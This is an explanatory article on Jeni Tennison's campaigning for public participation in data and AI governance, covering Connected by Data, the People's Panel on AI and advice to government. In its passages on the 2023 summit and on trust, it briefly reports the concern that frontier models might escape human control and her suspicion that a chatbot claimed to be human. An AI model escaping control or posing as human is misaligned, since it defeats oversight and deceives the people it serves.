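While she was vice president, Tennison also co-chaired the data governance working group of the Global Partnership on AI with Maja Bogataj. The partnership is an international body through which governments and experts cooperate on AI policy. Tennison had the group's members, about 30 experts, draft proposals for two-year programmes that governments or other funders might take up, because she did not want the group to be "a once-a-month talking shop".

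They began with around 30 ideas and in January 2021 cut them to seven, ranging from privacy-enhancing technologies to international rules on text and data mining. By May they had two projects. One was to help set up data institutions or data trusts, and Tennison admitted the group was being "deliberately ambiguous" about which. The other, on data justice, would produce guidance for AI developers, policymakers and affected communities on who has access to the data behind AI systems and who is represented in it. The group spent its small budget on consultants, and she thought the main benefit would be to raise the international profile of both subjects.

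## Why did she found Connected by Data, and what has she argued about AI?

When Tennison left the Open Data Institute at the end of 2021, she wanted to help people affected by data influence how organisations use it. Many academics and think tanks already favoured public participation in data governance, meaning decisions about collecting, using and sharing data. But, as she wrote in the foreword to Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2022-23*, "no one was campaigning to make it happen".

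The pandemic had made the question more urgent, because the response relied on sensitive data about people's health, travel and finances. In *Why we're winding up in 2027*, Tennison (2026) recalled thinking that the evidence and arguments for participation already existed, and that only a campaign could turn them into policy and practice.

She started Connected by Data in March 2022 with one of the last fellowships from the Shuttleworth Foundation, which has since closed. After a year, the organisation had six part-time staff and eight funders. Of its £325,000 income, £264,000 came as unrestricted grants.

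### The case against data ownership

Connected by Data's *Strategic roadmap 2022-2023* included plans to challenge the language of data ownership and to show where individual consent fails. A common proposal for protecting people is to let them own the data about themselves, or at least to require their consent before anyone uses it, but organisations use data about some people to make decisions about others.

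Predictive policing is a good example. Suppose a police force feeds its records of past stops and arrests into software that predicts where crime will happen. The software picks out one neighbourhood, and officers then stop more people there. A resident who has never dealt with the police is now more likely to be stopped because of what officers recorded about her neighbours. Owning her data would not help her, because she has no record to withhold. Even if all her neighbours owned theirs, the software could probably make the same prediction from the records of those who agreed to share.

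Tennison argues for collective data governance, in which the people affected by a use of data have a joint say in it. *Let’s give people power over AI*, an essay she wrote with her colleague Tim Davies, gives the example of software that directs police patrols. Residents might accept it if it sent patrols to streets with a spate of burglaries, but might reject it if it led to more use of stop-and-search powers in areas with large ethnic minority communities. The technology is similar in both cases, so people have to judge the details of each use.

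In notes published by Connected by Data (2026), Davies called individual rights both necessary and inadequate. In evidence to Parliament, Connected by Data asked for AI regulation that recognises effects on whole groups and gives affected people a right to help develop and govern AI. It also asked for real penalties and redress, and for organisations representing those people to be able to act for them.

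The last step is the weakest, because even if a use of data affects a whole neighbourhood, the neighbourhood need not make the decision itself. An elected council or a regulator could decide for it. Tennison and Davies reply that the people affected have the moral authority to make such choices, and that the companies selling and installing the technology do not. This is a better argument against leaving decisions to companies than against leaving them to elected representatives.

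### Cost, delay, small panels and power

Participation involves costs beyond running a meeting. Connected by Data spent more than half of its 2026 conference money on helping people attend. Tennison and Davies propose keeping costs down by working locally and through existing bodies, such as unions, school governing boards and patient associations. This would avoid having to train the whole population to judge AI or hold a national exercise for every decision.

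Local work doesn't remove the delay. One of the organisation's quicker projects, on AI in schools, took six months to get from its first workshop in July 2025 to new government standards in January 2026. That is fast for public policy but slow compared with how quickly AI products are released.

Critics can also object that a dozen people on a panel cannot represent a country. Tennison approaches this objection by distinguishing "thin" from "thick" involvement, a distinction she took from a 2023 essay by Jacob Foster. Thin involvement collects people's first reactions or data from their everyday transactions, while thick involvement asks them to think hard about a complicated question. She believes both are necessary. A survey can reach thousands of people and show whether a panel's starting views are common, but it can't show what they would conclude after days of discussion.

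The hardest objection is that an organisation can consult people and then do what it had already planned. Tennison and Davies accept that getting those who control data and AI to take notice is a separate task from consulting people. They propose organised pressure from groups such as unions, which can campaign when an employer or public body won't listen. The proposed legal right to participate would also help, but it is not yet law.

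### From data to AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after Connected by Data began. Tennison found that the pressing debates were suddenly about the data used to train such systems and the systems' effects on creative and other workers. Her argument still largely applied, because these systems also use many people's data in ways that affect others.

The organisation was already collecting workers' experiences of automated management. Alexandru Iftimie, an Uber driver, told it, "You never know when they are going to deactivate you". It also brought campaign groups together to work on the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. In early 2024 Tennison argued that the bill would make scandals like the Post Office's more likely and justice harder to obtain. In that scandal, faulty accounting software called Horizon led to the wrongful conviction of sub-postmasters.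 The bill lapsed when the government called the 2024 general election.

### The 2023 AI Safety Summit

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter calling the British government's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, "a missed opportunity". Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the Open Data Institute. Adam Cantwell-Corn, not Tennison, spoke for Connected by Data in the announcement.

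The signatories objected to the guest list and the agenda. They wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of the most advanced systems. They wanted attention to present harms, such as workers fired by an algorithm or borrowers judged by their postcode.

The government defended its narrow agenda by arguing that the most capable general-purpose models might help people carry out cyber or biological attacks, or might escape human control, and that no country could deal with these dangers alone. Other international bodies were already working on problems such as bias and misinformation. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that the prime minister's representative, Matt Clifford, blamed the small venue for the 100-person guest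 limit.

The case for a summit on frontier risks was sound. "Remote" and "speculation" are the weakest words in the letter, but its complaint about the guest list did not depend on them. Tennison's argument for joint decisions applies especially strongly to a catastrophe, because it would harm people who had never used the system that caused it.

### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data also organised a panel of ordinary people to follow the summit and the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside it to widen the discussion beyond frontier safety. The Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lottery, wrote to a list of people who had signed up for such invitations. More than 490 expressed interest, according to Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*. The foundation selected 12 at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, regions and familiarity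 with AI, among other things, and 11 took part. People who join such a list may be unusually keen to discuss public affairs, and quotas for age or region do not correct for that.

Members met on Zoom on 25 October, then spent four days in London with professional facilitators from HVM, whose *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) lists the Mozilla Foundation and others as supporters. They went to Fringe events, questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. On 3 November they presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023) listed in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*:

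- a global governing body for AI, with citizens among its members
- a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions
- efforts to raise awareness of AI across society
- training for people whose work changes, perhaps with contributions from employers
- a continued national conversation, including a permanent role for the panel
- a shared vision of life in which AI serves human needs
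- openness from everyone involved, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models

The panel was less dismissive of extreme risks than the open letter. Its members welcomed the summit's declaration on AI safety and wanted to hear more about practical protection against AI "as a possible weapon of mass destruction". They also wanted more on current harms, climate change and the power of technologists.

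According to Tennison and Davies, most members arrived afraid of AI and became more hopeful as they learned the tools' limits. They found, for example, that ChatGPT could not tell them that day's weather, which later chatbots could do by searching the web. The group showed that beginners could agree on detailed proposals within a week, but the organisers' impression of 11 people is not strong evidence that deliberation makes the public hopeful.

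Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) urged the hosts of later summits to run similar panels. The panel's members kept meeting every month, which nobody had planned. One member, Margaret Colling, helped launch Let's Talk AI, a national campaign on AI literacy, in April 2026. Susan Oman, an academic involved in that field, drew "a clear line of impact" from the panel to the campaign. This is evidence that the panel influenced other campaigners, but not that it influenced the government.

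### AI in public services

Tennison has since worked more closely with officials. She joined an outside panel advising on the government's "digital centre", a merger of several technology teams in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In posts from that time, she distinguished between two problems lumped together as "AI adoption": whether public bodies adopt AI, and whether the public uses the services built with it.

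She now chairs the Responsible AI Advisory Panel of the Government Digital Service (GDS). The panel first met on 2 March 2026, and GDS lists 14 other members, including Cantwell-Corn, now at the TUC, and Neil Lawrence, who helped propose bottom-up data trusts. According to GDS (2026), much of the second meeting, in June, was about how the government tells the public about its AI tools.

In an update published by GDS (2026), Tennison reported that public bodies find it hard to test the answers of large language models, even when the software looks up official material first. They often have no set of well-answered questions to compare the answers with. She wrote that a company might be able to rely on a disclaimer, but wrong advice from a public service can harm people who follow it and reduce trust in the state.

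She acknowledged that her own panel cannot certify that public bodies are acting responsibly, or represent everyone their AI affects. Its members are appointed professionals, which makes it quite different from the People's Panel. It is a pilot, with an independent final report due when its first term ends.

Her work with unions was closer to the original campaign. Between July 2025 and April 2026, Connected by Data and the TUC ran a programme on AI for nine education unions, with money from the Ford Foundation. Eighteen officials took part, from unions representing teachers, lecturers, heads, support staff and educational psychologists. In monthly sessions, they studied an aspect of AI in education and planned how to respond. In a joint statement, they called for educators to have a voice in decisions about AI and educational technology.

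A parallel project, Have Your Say, gave teachers materials for discussing generative AI with their students. More than 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings took part. The table shows the results of this and other work, mostly as reported in Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26*.

| Work | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Student discussions, with the Department for Education | Informed the department's updated safety standards for AI products |
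| Workshop with the Office for Statistics Regulation | A toolkit on public involvement, published with the revised code of practice |
| Comments on the government's draft Data and AI Ethics Framework | More emphasis on participation by the public and workers |
| Programme for education unions | A joint statement of what the unions want |
| Two open letters on teaching the public about AI | A minister answered the first; the second was awaiting a reply |
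| Plan for local AI governance, led by the Local Government Association | Sought government funding but stalled |

The evidence is best for the student project, because Fay Skevington, an official at the department, confirmed that the students' views "directly informed" the standards, though without saying which requirements they changed. The first three rows list changes to official guidance, a real result for a small organisation. None of these changes gives affected people the legal right to participate that Connected by Data had asked Parliament for.

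### AI and trust

On 23 November 2026, in Connected by Data's *AI and trust in relational public services*, Tennison discussed people on the receiving end of AI. A conference had advertised her as a speaker without asking her. When she complained, she got a polite, complete reply, which she recognised from its phrasing as AI-written. She had assumed that the original mistake was human oversight, but the reply made her suspect that the organisers relied too heavily on unreliable AI, and she lost trust in them.

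By contrast, she hardly minded when she booked an eye appointment on WhatsApp and wondered afterwards whether she had been talking to a chatbot. It was a simple transaction that a form could have handled as well. She cited studies in which people rated AI-written replies more highly than human ones but generally chose to receive human ones. If that holds for public services, a department that tests only the quality of its AI's messages could miss damage to its relationship with the people who receive them.

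Her two stories also show how unreliable such guesses are. On WhatsApp, she suspected the other party was a machine, but it claimed to be human. At the conference, she was sure that AI had been used, judging only by the style. She noted that no general rule or custom requires people to declare when they use AI to communicate, so everyone has to guess.

### Why close after five years?

Tennison planned from the start for Connected by Data to last three to five years. She usually explains to funders that technology and society change quickly, so the problem she identified in 2021 would not be the problem of 2026. A fixed term let the team concentrate on the 2021 problem and then reconsider everything.

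She also thought that planning to close would improve the organisation's behaviour. Charities compete for grants and credit, but an organisation that expects to close has more reason to share its work and strengthen its partners. She could fit its size to the money she raised, and her colleagues could plan their next jobs instead of facing a sudden collapse. She admitted that she also chose this approach because she prefers starting things to running them.

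The fixed term had drawbacks. Some funders turned down projects even though Connected by Data would have finished them, because it wouldn't be around afterwards to build on the work. Trust between partners also takes years to grow. Nearly 150 people had joined the Data and AI Civil Society Network, which the organisation set up, but few had offered to help run it. Tennison couldn't tell whether they found the meetings unhelpful or expected her team to keep running the network.

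In September 2025 the board discussed what would happen after the organisation's fifth year ended in March 2027. Members broadly agreed that it would not continue in its current form without Tennison (Macaulay, 2025, *Governance Board*). They were confident that others would carry on the policy research, but less sure that others would provide practical help with public engagement. The clear gap would be in campaigning, which had no funding and was the gap Tennison had set out to fill in 2021.

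According to the minutes, public participation is a difficult message to campaign on because people first need persuading that it is worthwhile. A small example came from a Geneva AI exhibition in July 2026, where a booth promoted a "Citizens' Track" on AI governance. Connected by Data's *Reflections from an Expo Booth* (2026) reports that a few visitors thought this was software to track people's citizenship status.

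The board also asked whether a successor could use the existing company, to save the work of setting up a new one. Tennison called such possibilities "regenerations", after *Doctor Who*, and said they felt "a bit like cheating". She listed three: hosting joint projects such as the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, becoming a loose umbrella for independent consultants, and supporting grassroots campaigns. In August 2026, Macaulay wrote in *Weeknotes* that a proposal would go to the board in September. In late November, Connected by Data's *Ending Well* page, where the organisation had promised to document its closure, still gave no decision, so the plan to wind up in 2027 stands.

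### Her current posts

At the start of December 2026, Tennison was still executive director of Connected by Data and chair of the government's Responsible AI panel. Her Connected by Data biography also lists her as a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and an adjunct professor at Southampton's Web Science Institute. She sits on the boards of Creative Commons and the Information Law and Policy Centre. The biography still includes the Shuttleworth fellowship, although the foundation has closed. Her roles at the Global Partnership on AI, the Bennett Institute for Public Policy and the Open Contracting Partnership have ended, though older biographies list them as current.
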